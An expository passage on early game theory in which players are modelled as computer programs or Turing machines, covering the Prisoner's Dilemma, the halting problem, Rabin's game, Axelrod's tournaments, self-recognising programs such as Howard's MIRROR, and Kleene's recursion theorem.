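# Early game theory of players modelled as computer programs and Turing machines

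## What does it mean for a program to play a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as his own. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The theory usually assumes that the players are rational, meaning that each works out which action serves him best and takes it. In the 1980s and 1990s several economists and logicians, Preston McAfee and Ken Binmore among the first, replaced the rational player with a computer program. In many of their models each program receives its opponent's full text. Most of the games have two players who move once and at the same time.

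### Two small games

The best known of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for playing D. One is that (D, D) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices that are best replies to each other. A best reply earns a player the most he can get against his opponent's choice. If both players cooperate, either can raise his payoff from 2 to 3 by switching. If only one cooperates, he can raise his from 0 to 1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches falls from 1 to 0. Another argument is that D is safer, because it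 guarantees at least 1, while C may bring 0. Game theorists call the choice with the best guaranteed result the maximin strategy.

Howard considers dominance the most powerful argument. Against a cooperator, D earns 3 where C earns 2; against a defector, D earns 1 where C earns 0. So D is better by one unit whatever the opponent does, and a player can see this without knowing anything about the opponent. But two players who both follow the argument get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by both playing C.

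Few games let a player ignore his opponent so completely. In the Battle of the Sexes two people would rather do the same thing than different things, but they disagree about which thing it should be:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both (a, a) and (b, b) are Nash equilibria, and no action dominates. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, uses this game to show that a player can learn little from the payoffs about what to do. Suppose player 1, who picks the row, knows that player 2 is demanding and always goes for the highest payoff. Then player 2 will play b, and player 1 should play b too and settle for a payoff of 1. But if player 2 is demanding only against weak opponents, player 1 has to know whether player 2 thinks he is weak, which depends on how player 2 thinks player 1 decides. Player 2 has the same problem when reasoning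 about player 1.

The problem remains even when the game has only one equilibrium, as Rubinstein shows by changing one cell. When player 1 plays b and player 2 plays a, they now get 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 0. This gives player 2 a higher payoff from a than from b in both rows, and (a, a) is the only equilibrium. Player 1 still cannot determine his best action from the table alone, because a is best for him if player 2 plays a, but b is best if player 2 plays b. He also has to know that player 2 does not take dominated actions. In all these cases, player 1 lacks a description of how player 2 chooses an action based on the payoffs.

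### Why players cannot be arbitrary response functions

Rubinstein calls such a description a player's "type". A type might specify always playing a, or being friendly to friendly players and aggressive to the rest. He then supposes that every player can consult his opponent's complete type, as if it were written on the opponent's forehead, an image he takes from Binmore. Rubinstein himself says this is a strong assumption. In the usual account of equilibrium, a player knows how others behave, probably because he has observed a settled pattern of play. Here, before anyone has acted, he can consult the rule his opponent uses to decide.

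The most general way to model a type would be as a response function, a table that lists one action for every type the player could meet. But no collection of types can include all such tables, because there are always more tables than types. With two types and two actions, for example, each table has two entries and there are four ways to fill it in, so at least two tables match no type. If all four become types, each table needs four entries, which makes 16 possible tables. If those 16 become types, there are 65,536.

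Infinite collections do not help, by an argument that goes back to Georg Cantor. Suppose that some collection of types, finite or infinite, did contain a type for every response function. Write *r*ₜ(*s*) for the action that type *t* takes on meeting type *s*. Now define a new response function *f* by letting *f*(*t*) be, for each type *t*, the opposite of *r*ₜ(*t*), the action *t* takes on meeting its own type. Then *f* differs from the table of every type *t* at the entry for *t*, so no type in the collection has *f* as its table, which contradicts the supposition. Rubinstein makes the point in terms of cardinality, the size of a set. The set of types would have to be as large as the set of all functions defined on it, which is impossible.

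A theory in which players respond to each other's types therefore needs some restriction on what a type can be. Rubinstein treats a type as an algorithm that takes the finite description of the opponent's algorithm as input and outputs an action. This removes the circularity, because an algorithm is a finite text and one can define all the finite texts without first saying how they respond to one another. There are still far more response functions than algorithms, so most response functions cannot be carried out by any algorithm. This seems a small loss for a theory of how players deliberate, since a player could not follow such a rule anyway. But the restriction also rules out "Be friendly to friendly players" as it stands, because that rule gives no procedure for finding out from a text whether its owner is friendly.

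### Programs, numbers and halting

Proving anything about all algorithms requires an exact definition of an algorithm. The standard one is based on the machine that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For combinations of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of instructions determines what the machine writes on the square, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Later versions of the definition add a halting state, in which the machine stops and the contents of the tape are its output. The definition does not guarantee that a machine will ever reach this state.

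The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a person could do by rote with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that "by rote" means following a finite list of exact instructions without insight or ingenuity. The thesis allows authors in this literature to describe a program in ordinary English and trust that someone could turn the description into a machine table. Rubinstein says that he relies on it in this way.

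One program can be the input to another because every program can be written as a number. Turing's own example is a machine with four instructions that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. The first instruction tells the machine, when it is in state 1 on a blank square, to write 0, move right and go to state 2. Turing abbreviates this to the letters DADDCRDAA and a semicolon, then replaces each character with a digit to get 3133253117. The four instructions together make a 47-digit number, from which anyone can recover the machine. Turing called this a description number, but game theorists more often call it a Gödel number, after Kurt Gödel, who had earlier coded the formulas of arithmetic as numbers. Any code works as long as a program can translate in both directions, so a program's text and its Gödel number can be treated as interchangeable.

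Turing also described a universal machine, which takes the text of any program *p* and an input *x*, and carries out the instructions of *p* on *x* one at a time. If *p* halts on *x*, the universal machine halts with the same output. Otherwise it runs for ever, without any signal that *p* will not halt.

No program, however clever, can give that warning in every case. This is the halting problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the short, popular proof that no program can solve it. Suppose there were a program H that, for every program *p* and every input *x*, always halted and correctly reported whether *p* halts on *x*. One could then write another program, K, that takes the text of a program *p* and runs H to check whether *p* halts when given its own text as input. K loops forever if H reports that *p* halts, and halts at once if H reports that *p*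 does not.

When K runs on its own text, it loops if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it does not. H's report is wrong in both cases, but H is correct by assumption, so K cannot exist. Since everything in K apart from H is easy to write, H cannot exist either.

K is a diagonal program, which means it is built to do the opposite of what another program predicts. It is constructed in the same way as the function *f* above. The theorem shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Many particular cases are still easy, such as a program whose only instruction is to print D and stop. Hard cases can't always be settled by running the program. If it halts, the run will eventually show this, but a program still running after a million steps may halt at the next step or never.

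### The code-reading game

In a game between programs, let *p* be player 1's program and *q* player 2's. Player 1's action is *p*(*q*), the output of *p* when its input is the text of *q*, and player 2's action is *q*(*p*). The payoffs come from the game's ordinary payoff table. Nakayama defines the game this way in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, where each program receives a number that encodes its opponent's program. He notes that a program may decode the number and simulate the opponent, ignore the number and play a fixed action, or produce no output.

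Rubinstein gives each program only its opponent's text as input, not its own. He finds this more natural and says that the choice does not alter the essence of his results. Howard imagines a tournament with many matches and lets programs keep records of earlier games, but he counts any stored data as part of the program. A program whose records change therefore becomes a different program, and its opponent receives the new text, including the records.

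The obvious way for a program to play is to simulate its opponent and choose a best reply. This works against a program that always plays *a*, but not against one that uses the same method. To find *q*(*p*), the program *p* runs *q* on the text of *p*. But *q* begins by running *p* on the text of *q*, and this simulated *p* begins by running *q* again. The simulations continue without end, so neither program ever returns an action.

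The table for an ordinary game gives payoffs only for pairs of actions, so it does not cover a player who never moves. Rubinstein therefore assigns each player a default action, which the player takes if his program never halts or halts with an output that does not name an available action. He admits that this assumption is arbitrary, and he sees the need for it as a sign that the standard model of a game omits details that become essential once the analysis includes deliberation.

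The arbitrary choice of default action can decide the result. Suppose two programs in the Battle of the Sexes simulate each other forever. If the default action is b for both players, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If it is a for player 1 and b for player 2, they both get 0. The halting problem also remains, because although the default action gives every pair of programs a definite outcome, no program can work out, for every pair, whether the default will apply.

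Howard instead requires every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. A referee can then settle any match by waiting for the limit to pass. But speed now matters, and a program may be unable to simulate its opponent only because it runs out of time.

### Choosing an action and choosing a program

So far the programs have been given, and the only question was what each would do. Another question is which program a player should send. In what Rubinstein calls the machine game, each player chooses a program, and the payoff to a pair of programs is whatever they earn when they meet in the code-reading game. A player who picks a program is choosing how to respond to the texts his opponent might send.

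The two levels can give different advice, and three simple programs are enough to show it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. ALWAYS C and ALWAYS D ignore their input. The third, SELECTIVE, contains a stored copy of the text of ALWAYS C; it plays C if its input matches that copy and D otherwise. The payoffs are:

| | ALWAYS C | ALWAYS D | SELECTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALWAYS C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
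| **ALWAYS D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **SELECTIVE** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The four cells at the top left are the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where ALWAYS D dominates ALWAYS C. The third column breaks the dominance, because against SELECTIVE, ALWAYS C earns 2 and ALWAYS D earns 1. ALWAYS C is a best reply to SELECTIVE among all programs, since any other text gets D in return and so can earn at most 1. Both programs play C in that match, yet the action C is not a best reply to C, because D would earn 3. A player cannot get that 3, because he would have to send a different text to play D, and SELECTIVE would respond to the new text with D.

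The dominance argument compares C and D while holding the opponent's action fixed. This is valid when a player chooses an action, but when a player chooses a program that the opponent's program will read, the opponent's action can change with the choice. That alone does not make cooperation stable, since a player who sent SELECTIVE against ALWAYS C would have earned 3 instead of 2 by sending ALWAYS D.

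## Who first put programs in the place of players, and why?

### Holmes, Moriarty and perfect foresight

Two programs that simulate each other never choose an action. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern described the same problem for people half a century before anyone modelled players as programs. He illustrated it with a chase from one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, first in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 essay on perfect foresight.

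Sherlock Holmes leaves London on the Dover train, meaning to cross to the Continent, and sees his enemy Professor Moriarty at the station. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off at an intermediate stop and escapes. Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had foreseen this. Moriarty would have gone to the intermediate stop. But if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on the train to Dover, and if Moriarty had foreseen that, he would have gone to Dover after all. This reasoning could continue without end, so the two might never have acted.

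Morgenstern was criticising theories of economic equilibrium that assumed everyone had perfect foresight. Holmes's choice depends on what he foresees Moriarty doing, which depends on what Moriarty foresees Holmes doing, so if both have perfect foresight, neither has a starting point for his reasoning. Greater intelligence just makes the chain of reasoning longer, and Morgenstern thought only an arbitrary decision could end it.

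The mathematician John von Neumann showed that neither player has to predict the other in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each can choose at random, with odds that protect him whatever his opponent does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern returned to the chase in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave Moriarty 100 for catching Holmes at either place, 0 if he waits at Dover while Holmes gets off early, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover and gets away to the Continent. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. If Holmes gets off early, Moriarty can expect 0.4 × 100, which is also 40. Holmes can keep Moriarty's expected payoff at 40 by getting off early with probability 0.6.

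This does not carry over to games in which the players' interests partly coincide. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both play safe do worse than two who cooperate. Sixty years after Morgenstern's book, Howard still judged that game theory had defined rational play for zero-sum games but had failed to do so for other games.

### A winning strategy that no program can follow

In 1957 the logician Michael Rabin described a game in which one player has a winning strategy but no computable one, so proving that a good strategy exists does not show that anyone can carry it out. He arrived at it by reworking the Gale–Stewart game, a game from pure mathematics in which two players take turns choosing numbers forever. Velupillai (2009), in *Uncomputability and undecidability in economic theory*, presents this reworking as the model for making economic theory algorithmic.

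Suppes (1958), in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, describes Rabin's three-move game and the idea of the proof. Both players know a computable function *g* from whole numbers to whole numbers. Player I names a number *i*. Player II hears *i* and names a number *j*. Player I hears *j* and names a number *k*. Player I wins if *g*(*k*) = *i* + *j*; otherwise player II wins.

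Let G be the set of all values that *g* can take. Player I can win only if *i* + *j* lies in G, and can then find a winning *k* by computing *g*(0), *g*(1), *g*(2) and so on until the sum turns up. So to win, player II has to choose *j* to put the sum outside G. This can be easy, as when *g*(*k*) = 2*k*. G is then the set of even numbers, and player II wins by making the sum odd.

Rabin's *g* makes G what logicians call a simple set. A program can list the members of such a set, and infinitely many numbers lie outside it, but no program can list an infinite collection of numbers that all lie outside it. Player II still has a winning strategy, because whatever *i* is, some larger number lies outside G, and player II can name the difference between that number and *i*.

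If a program could compute a winning reply *f*(*i*) to every *i*, then *i* + *f*(*i*) would always lie outside G. These sums would grow without limit, since each is at least as large as *i*. By printing the sums for *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, a program could list infinitely many numbers outside G. The definition of a simple set rules this out, so player II has no computable winning strategy. Player II does have a winning strategy that no program can compute, so player I has no winning strategy of any kind.

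The American logician Emil Post showed in 1944 that simple sets exist by constructing one, here called G. All the programs that print lists of numbers are numbered from 0 and run side by side, a few steps of each at a time. The first number greater than 2*e* that program *e* prints goes into G, and program *e* is ignored from then on. Any program *e* that prints infinitely many different numbers eventually prints one greater than 2*e*, so at least one of its numbers is in G. Infinitely many numbers still stay out of G, because for every *n*, only programs 0 to *n* − 1 can contribute a number no greater than 2*n*, and each contributes at most one, which leaves at least *n* + 1 of the numbers from 0 to 2*n* outside G.

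Rabin needed G to be this special. If G were merely a set whose membership no program could test, player II might still have an easy win. For example, if G contained only even numbers, he could again win by making the sum odd.

Rabin also considered repeated play in which player II uses the same computable strategy each time. Suppes reports that player I can discover how to win after a finite number of plays. Player II's program must fail against some opening number, so player I can try one opening after another, note the replies, and keep computing values of *g* until one of them equals a sum he has already seen. Then he repeats the opening that produced that sum.

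Later logicians asked how far beyond computation such strategies lie. Player II could win Rabin's three-move game with an oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any given program halts, because he could ask it whether a search for a given sum among the values of *g* would ever succeed. Games that never end can be much harder. In *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, Blass (1972) found that when players name numbers forever under computable rules, the winner may need a strategy from arbitrarily high in the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, which ranks non-computable functions by the strength of the oracle they require.

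The economist Alain Lewis found a similar gap in the choices of a single person. His *Recursive Rational Choice* distinguishes a computable description of someone's options and preferences from a computable procedure for picking the best option. His 1987 report *On Turing Degrees of Walrasian Models and a General Impossibility Result* restates his earlier result that such a description can exist without such a procedure. Velupillai counts Lewis among the pioneers of computable economics, but says that his work did not change the ordinary practice of mathematical economists.

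Rabin's proof depends on the players having infinitely many numbers to choose from. In a game with a finite table, a player can write any strategy as a finite list, and a program can follow it. The economists of the 1980s worked mostly with finite tables, so the obstacles they found came instead from the infinitely many programs a player might face as opponents.

### Programs as tournament entrants

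Rabin's theorem concerns what a program could do as a player, but the opponent need not be a program. Howard credits the idea of having programs play games in place of people to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who published the results of two computer tournaments in 1980.

Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes Axelrod's tournaments. In 1979 Axelrod invited professional game theorists to send him programs for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. He received fourteen and added one that chose at random. The programs were 4 to 77 lines long, written in Basic. Each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. The winner was the shortest entry, TIT FOR TAT, by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates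 on the first move and then repeats its opponent's previous move.

A game theorist who enters a tournament has to write down what his player will do after every possible history, not just submit the instruction "play rationally". Anyone can then run the program and see how it fares, though the result depends on which other programs it plays. Hofstadter reports that Axelrod replayed the first tournament with different sets of entrants and found several programs that would have won if someone had entered them. One was TIT FOR TWO TATS, which retaliates only after two defections.

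Axelrod's programs had access to their opponents' moves but not their code. Even so, one entrant, J. Graaskamp, submitted a program designed to recognise a copy of itself. As Howard notes, it could only do this from how the other program played the first 56 moves, and it then changed its own play accordingly. In a game played only once, there are no earlier moves to go by.

### Gödel numbers on foreheads

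Game theorists usually fill this gap by assuming that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on. By the mid-1980s Ken Binmore, an economist at the London School of Economics, had come to think that this assumption was too vague to build on. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) remarks that one could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which a move may convey information, each with a serious claim to be the right one. Each notion is a view about what rational players would do, so the rivalry meant that "rational" did not yet have a settled meaning. Binmore proposed modelling how the players think, with computing machines as the model.

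The forehead image is part of this research programme. Howard, like Rubinstein, credits it to Binmore, but he cites no publication for it. Howard and Binmore both worked at the London School of Economics, so Howard may have heard it from him.

Reading the number on an opponent's forehead gives a player a different kind of knowledge from Morgenstern's perfect foresight. Morgenstern's Holmes foresees what Moriarty will do, which already depends on what Moriarty foresees about Holmes. A player who reads a forehead learns only a finite text that somebody wrote before the game began, and he has to work out for himself what follows from it. The regress can still occur, but it is now a defect of particular programs, and one can look for other programs that avoid it.

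Howard took up the idea because he thought that replacing people with programs often made a philosophical problem clearer. He had already done this in a 1975 paper on statistical inference. This time the problem was Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each can reason that if he cooperates, the other will too. Howard calls the argument unusual. It seems to let a player bring about the other's choice with no way of influencing it, and Howard wanted to stay out of the "murky waters" of free will, determinism and backwards causation.

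Howard therefore dropped the assumption that the players know each other to be rational, which he considered unclear without a definition of "rational", and assumed instead that they know each other's algorithms. A program can then check Rapoport's claim that the players are alike. Howard wrote a program, MIRROR, that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

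### McAfee's manuscript

Just before his paper went to press, Howard discovered an unpublished article by Preston McAfee of the University of Western Ontario, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, dated 1984. He added a note saying that McAfee had independently established both that a program can recognise itself and how this applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Howard learned of McAfee's manuscript late, which is a little surprising because Binmore had listed it in the references of his 1987 article. Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990) also cites it. Rubinstein's 1998 book refers readers to it, although it takes its presentation of the self-recognising program from Howard. By Howard's own account, McAfee's version is four years older, but Howard's was published first.

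Howard and McAfee solved the same problem but, to judge by their titles, had different concerns. Howard's title mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he turned to computability to state Rapoport's argument exactly. McAfee's title mentions economic decisions in general. This is closer to the question Lewis was pursuing in the same years, which was whether any procedure could make the choices that economists attribute to people.

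### The London School of Economics

McAfee was in Ontario and Axelrod in Michigan, but much of the work in between passed through London. Binmore and Howard both gave the London School of Economics as their address, and its economics research centre, STICERD, circulated several of the early papers as discussion papers before journals printed them. These included Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* in 1985 and, in 1986, *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, which Rubinstein wrote with Dilip Abreu. Binmore's *Remodeled Rational Players* followed in 1987 and David Canning's *Rationality and Game Theory When Players Are Turing Machines* in 1988. With four papers on players as machines in four years, these authors probably knew of one another's work early on, though appearing in the series does not show that they worked at the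 centre or agreed with one another.

Abreu and Rubinstein modelled players as finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and so can remember only a limited amount about the past. They studied long repeated games in which each machine sees the other's moves, as in Axelrod's tournaments, and asked what happens when players prefer simple strategies to complicated ones. Canning modelled players as Turing machines, and Binmore's use of Gödel numbers requires the same kind of machine. The limits on these players are the ones that remain even with unlimited memory and time.

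By 1990 these papers formed a literature that a newcomer could build on. Luca Anderlini, who had issued a discussion paper at Cambridge in 1988, cited McAfee, Binmore, Howard and Canning together. He gave his Turing machines all the relevant information about the game and asked whether any could always play the correct strategy against its opponent's choice.

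## How can a program recognise a copy of itself?

SELECTIVE recognises ALWAYS C by comparing its input with a stored copy of that program's text. A program cannot recognise a copy of itself this way, because its text would have to contain a complete copy of itself as well as the instructions that do the comparing. If the text is 500 characters long, the copy alone takes up all 500. The program also does not receive its own text as input.

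Howard found a way round this problem, as McAfee had done independently. A text that repeats itself can be rebuilt from something shorter, so Howard wrote a program that consists of the same passage twice and stores the passage only once.

### Howard's algorithm

Howard first gives the algorithm in ordinary English. It is a passage of instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. If the passage is called A, the whole algorithm is A"A". The A outside the quotation marks contains the instructions to follow, and the A inside them is stored data. In paraphrase, the instructions are:

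1. Check that the input begins with the text quoted at the end of these instructions.
2. Check that the rest of the input is that same text again, in quotation marks.
3. If both checks succeed, report that the input is the same algorithm. Otherwise report that it is different.

Suppose the input is the algorithm's own text, A"A". Step 1 compares the beginning of the input with the stored A, character by character, and finds a match. The rest of the input is an opening quotation mark, A and a closing quotation mark. Step 2 requires exactly this, so the algorithm reports that the input is the same.

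Suppose the input differs by one character, with "Reed" in place of "Read", the first word of Howard's passage. Step 1 fails at the third letter, and the algorithm reports that the input is different. If the misspelling is inside the quotation marks, step 1 succeeds, but step 2 fails at the third letter after the opening mark. An input with "Reed" in both places also fails, because although it repeats itself as Howard's algorithm does, the passage it repeats is not A.

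The two checks together determine every character of the input, so only A"A" can pass. The algorithm can test for its own full text while storing only part of it, because it uses the stored passage twice, once as it stands and once in quotation marks. MIRROR runs this test on its opponent's text.

### The same test in BASIC

Howard's appendix implements the algorithm as a 37-line BASIC program. Lines 10 to 180 are the instructions. Lines 190 to 360 are the stored copy, and each consists of the word DATA followed by the text of one instruction line, without its line number. Line 370 is END. BASIC does not execute the text on a DATA line, but the READ command can fetch it as data.

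The program reads its opponent's text one line at a time and compares each line with one it builds from its own data. It goes through the 18 stored items twice. On the first pass, it puts a line number in front of each item to produce the instruction lines. The command RESTORE then sends it back to the first item. On the second pass, it puts a line number and the word DATA in front of each item to produce the DATA lines.

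| Stored item | Line built on the first pass | Line built on the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| linenum = 0 | 10 linenum = 0 | 190 DATA linenum = 0 |
| RESTORE | 50 RESTORE | 230 DATA RESTORE |
| STOP | 180 STOP | 360 DATA STOP |

After both passes the program checks that the last line of the input is 370 END. It prints "Different Program" and stops at the first mismatch, or prints "Same Program" if it finds none. The stored items omit line numbers because each item needs a different number on each pass. The program generates the numbers by counting up in tens.

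### Rubinstein's four commands

Rubinstein's version is closer to a Turing machine, and it puts the stored text first. Command 1 writes the text of commands 2, 3 and 4 on the tape. Command 2 checks that the input has four commands and that the last three match the tape. Command 3 checks that the input's command 1 is an instruction to write the text on the tape. Command 4 prints C if both checks succeed and D otherwise. As in Howard's program, the machine uses the stored text twice, to check the opponent's instructions and its stored data.

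The test is so strict that a one-word error in the printed book would make it fail. Command 3 contains the words "Write this text on the tape", but the copy of command 3 stored inside command 1 has "Write this on the tape". If a machine followed the printed text exactly and played against its own copy, command 2 would find a mismatch and the machine would print D.

Rubinstein also gives a one-sentence version that uses the word "is" in place of quotation marks. The sentence consists of a long phrase, the word "is", and the same phrase again. The phrase contains an instruction to print C if that phrase appears both before and after the third "is" in the input, and to print D otherwise. The phrase itself contains "is" twice, so the third "is" is the one between the two copies.

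### Kleene's recursion theorem

Howard and Rubinstein each had to devise a program that could recognise a copy of itself. A theorem of the American logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist in any general programming language. Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short 1938 paper (Moschovakis 2010, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*).

Take any computable task *f* with two inputs, a program's text and something else. The theorem states that there is a program *z* such that, for every input *x*,

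*z*(*x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

If one side has no value because its computation never halts, the other has no value either. The program *z* performs the task *f* with its own text as the first input, although it receives only *x*. A programmer can therefore include the step "obtain this program's own text" in any program.

To get a self-recognising program, let *f*(*p*, *x*) be C if *p* and *x* are the same text and D otherwise. This function is computable because it only compares two texts. The theorem then provides a program *z* that plays C when its input is *z* and D on any other input. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama uses the theorem to prove that self-recognising programs exist, and adds that there are infinitely many.

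The proof needs two facts about the programming language. One is that it has a program for every computable task. The other is that one can mechanically fix one of a program's inputs. Given a program *p* with two inputs and a value *y* for the first, there is a routine way to write a program S(*p*, *y*) that does on *x* whatever *p* does on *y* and *x*. For example, S can add *y* to *p* as stored data. The proof then takes three steps:

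1. Let *e* be a program that, on inputs *t* and *x*, writes out the text S(*t*, *t*) and then performs *f* on S(*t*, *t*) and *x*.
2. Let *z* be the program S(*e*, *e*).
3. On input *x*, *z* does what *e* does on *e* and *x*, which is to perform *f* on S(*e*, *e*) and *x*. But S(*e*, *e*) is *z*, so *z*(*x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

The program S(*e*, *e*) is *e* with the text of *e* stored inside it, just as Howard's algorithm is A with A in quotation marks. Moschovakis reports that when some of Kleene's students asked how he had found the proof, Kleene said he had just "fiddled around" with the assumption about S.

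The language can be very simple. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss uses one with only two symbols, 1 and #, and five kinds of instruction. His program diag takes any text and produces instructions for writing that text, followed by the text itself. Given its own text, diag produces a program that writes out diag's text and then runs diag on it. This new program outputs its own complete text. Moss leaves it as an exercise to write a program that recognises itself, and remarks that direct solutions to his exercises are usually shorter than those that use Kleene's theorem.

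### Two programs that recognise each other

Howard observes that his algorithm is easy to modify to produce two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises itself. He calls this a model of symbiosis. Rubinstein asks his readers to construct a pair of machines that recognise each other. Storing the opponent's text fails here too, because if P contained the whole of Q and Q the whole of P, each would have to be longer than the other.

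One solution is to put a label in front of Howard's algorithm. Let P be 1A"A" and Q be 2A"A", and let A now begin by checking that the input's label is 2 if the program's own label is 1, or 1 if its own label is 2. A then applies the same checks as before to everything after the label. When P meets Q, it finds the label 2, then A, then A in quotation marks, so it plays C. Q plays C against P for the same reason. When either program meets its own copy, the labels are the same, so it plays D.

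These two programs are nearly identical, but Kleene's theorem also yields pairs that are less alike. For example, Q can contain the whole text of P and play C only against that text. P cannot contain Q, which is longer, but it can build Q's text by obtaining its own text with Kleene's method and adding the remaining instructions of Q. It then compares the result with its input. Moss also covers a more general result, the logician Raymond Smullyan's double recursion theorem, which allows any two programs to be written so that each can use the texts of both.

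### Same text and same behaviour

All these programs test whether two texts are identical, not whether two programs behave alike. Two small changes to MIRROR show the difference. The first adds a space to one of its instruction lines, at a point where BASIC ignores spaces, and leaves the DATA lines alone. The resulting program, ONE SPACE, still builds its comparison lines from the old data, so it plays C against the original MIRROR and D against every other program, including its own copy. The second change adds a space to the corresponding DATA line as well. This gives TWO SPACES, the variant that Howard describes, which recognises its own copies but not the original. The table shows the action that the program in each row takes against the program in each column.

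| | MIRROR | ONE SPACE | TWO SPACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRROR** | C | D | D |
| **ONE SPACE** | C | D | D |
| **TWO SPACES** | D | D | C |

MIRROR and ONE SPACE take the same action against every possible opponent, but when they meet, ONE SPACE cooperates and MIRROR defects. Nakayama calls programs like ONE SPACE self-sacrificing and shows that every self-recognising program has such a counterpart. Extra spaces would produce populations divided into types that cooperate only among themselves, which Howard says is "scarcely unknown in the real world".

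No program can test in all cases whether another program behaves as it does, though it would seem better to cooperate with every program that does. Suppose a program called SAME always halted and correctly reported whether a given program behaves like MIRROR. By Kleene's theorem, one could write a diagonal program that obtains its own text and runs SAME on it. If SAME answers yes, the diagonal program plays D against everyone, which MIRROR does not do. If SAME answers no, it does whatever MIRROR would do with the same input. SAME is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

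This is an instance of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. The proof is the one used for SAME, with any program that has the property in place of MIRROR and any program that lacks it in place of ALWAYS D.

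A program can still recognise some of the programs that behave like it by examining their text. Nakayama does this with a fixed list of idle instructions, which have no effect when added to the end of a program. He calls two programs kin if removing the idle instructions from their ends leaves the same text. A program can always check this, because each text has only finitely many instructions to remove. By Kleene's theorem, there is then a program that plays C against its kin and D against all others. Since idle instructions change nothing, its kin behave as it does, and they all cooperate with one another.

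These kinship-recognising programs still defect against each other when they are not kin. Nakayama shows that no program can identify all the kinship-recognising programs and so cooperate with every one of them. He derives this from Rice's theorem, which does not quite apply because self-recognition does not depend on behaviour alone. MIRROR and ONE SPACE behave identically, but only MIRROR recognises itself. His conclusion is still correct, and another diagonal program proves it. Suppose a program, JUDGE, could tell whether any program is kinship-recognising. JUDGE would be wrong about a program that runs JUDGE on its own text, then plays D against everyone if the answer is yes and cooperates with exactly its own kin if the answer is no.

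## Does recognising a copy of oneself justify cooperation in a single game?

### The argument from similarity

Howard wrote MIRROR to make Rapoport's argument from similarity exact. Douglas Hofstadter had restated that argument in *Scientific American* in 1983. In Howard's account, the row player, Row, reasons that Column is equally rational and faces the same problem, so Column will reach the same decision as he does, just as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. If Row chooses D, both get 1, and if he chooses C, both get 2, so Row concludes that he should choose C.

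Howard notes that Rapoport did not press the argument for cooperation strongly and later supported a different solution to the dilemma. He also reports that most players in a tournament of Hofstadter's defected, so they seem to have preferred the dominance argument. But Howard finds reasoning like Rapoport's elsewhere. A Calvinist may abstain from sin in order to have been saved. A voter who is almost certain that one vote won't decide the election may vote anyway, reasoning that if he does, many people like him will have voted too.

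Philosophers still disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two ways to calculate a player's expected payoff. One treats his own choice as evidence about his opponent's. If *q* is the probability that the opponent makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 2*q* for C and *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q* for D. With these payoffs, C is better if *q* is greater than 3/4, and for an exact replica *q* is 1.

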